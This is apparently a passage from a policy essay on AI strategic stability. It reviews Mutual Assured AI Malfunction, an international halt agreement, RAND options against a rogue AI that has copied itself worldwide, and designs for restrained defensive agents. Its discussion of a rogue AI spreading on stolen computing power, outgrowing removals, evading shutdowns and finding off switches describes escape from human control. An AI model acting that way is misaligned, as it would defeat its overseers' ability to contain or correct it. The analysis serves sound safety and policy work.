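In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI. If one state came close, its rivals would sabotage its project by secretly spoiling the training of its models, hacking its data centres or, in the extreme, bombing them. They call the plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

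They reason that a superintelligent AI would endanger a state's rivals whether the state lost control of it or kept control and used it against them. They also think that sabotage is relatively easy, and that this kind of deterrence therefore already exists among the leading AI powers.

The main objection is that nobody can clearly see when a project has gone too far. AI progress is gradual and mostly happens indoors, whereas a nuclear missile launch is a distinct event. If states watched ten projects, and each independently had a 5 percent chance per year of being mistaken for a dangerous one, the chance of at least one false alarm in any given year would be about 40 percent.

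Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states can reduce this risk by announcing in advance what would trigger each response and by opening data centres to more scrutiny. They also suggest building data centres far from cities. These measures are sensible, but the same report lists setting thresholds and watching rival projects among the problems that technical fixes alone cannot solve.

Timing is another weakness. A state that fears a rival's AI has to act before the rival finishes, so every sign of progress adds pressure to strike, whereas two nuclear powers that can both retaliate after an attack have little reason to hurry. Sabotage would also do little against a rogue agent that had already copied itself to thousands of machines.

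*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that states instead agree to halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe uses of AI. This would give states less reason to attack each other's projects, but they would have to consent to the agreement and be able to detect cheating. A state that caught another cheating might face the same decision about sabotage.

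### Stopping a rogue AI that has spread worldwide

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. Vermeer told Vox that people often "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside, and damage to power grids could cripple people's own response. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack.

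A second option is to shut down the internet, for instance through the 13 root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would still work for about a day, and a rogue AI could use the numerical addresses directly. A shutdown would at best contain the AI, and it would hamper the people trying to remove it.

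Vermeer also considers two kinds of AI tool. One kind, "digital vermin", would copy themselves onto the machines that a rogue AI uses and tie up their computing power with useless calculations. In the earlier example, a population of agents running on stolen computing power doubled in 69 hours despite removals. If the vermin halved each agent's earnings, the population would shrink by half in about 139 hours.

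The machines' owners would lose computing power along with the rogue AI, as server owners did when rival cryptocurrency miners fought over their servers. The vermin would also have to rewrite themselves to survive, which could make them hard to remove afterwards. An off switch would help, but the rogue AI might find it.

The other tool, a "hunter/killer AI", would track down the rogue AI and delete it. It would have to be good enough to win and still stay under human control, and Vermeer suspects these requirements may conflict. One possible answer is that the hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from stolen machines.

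Both tools would enter other people's computers without permission, and foreign governments might treat them as an American attack. Vermeer responds that they are meant only for cases where the alternative is catastrophe. He thinks they are more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative and concludes that prevention is essential.

Vermeer's paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, because it concentrates on options with global reach. Those local measures are probably a better first response. Vermeer says that planning with other countries beforehand would allow quick local action, and a government that switches off machines on its own territory gives its rivals little reason for alarm.

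### Designs most likely to calm the contest

Limiting a defensive agent's powers is the most convincing way to reassure others. An owner could run the agent on a network that lets it connect only to machines on an approved list, making it the software equivalent of a fort. Inspectors can check such a list much more easily than they can check a model's goals.

Owners can also show what the agent is for by publishing its repairs and letting independent inspectors read its logs. They would have to keep some things secret, such as where they put fake passwords, but these traps only affect someone who has already broken in.

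Giving defenders separate owners limits the damage from one hijacked or misaligned defender, especially if the owners use different models. Separate ownership also makes it harder for one defender to dominate the rest. The owners can still share repairs and warnings without giving each other control of their machines.

People, rather than agents, should decide whether to retaliate. Jervis points out that a country able to survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its rival is doing. A company with clean backups is in a similar position. Its agent can disconnect the company's own machines within seconds, while people take longer to decide what to do about machines that belong to others. If a day's delay costs $20,000 and a mistaken strike costs $2 million, waiting a day to investigate is worthwhile if it would prevent a mistaken strike in more than 1 percent of cases. Waiting is harder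 to justify if the next attack could kill many people.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly recommend that the United States emphasize resilience instead of trying to win the AI race or slow it down. However, their strategy also includes ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military forces, which those rivals may find threatening.

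If legitimate defensive agents never enter other people's machines uninvited, owners can treat any agent that does so as an intruder. This restraint would make a rogue agent easier to recognise, but it would not calm one that seeks more computing power regardless of what its opponents do.
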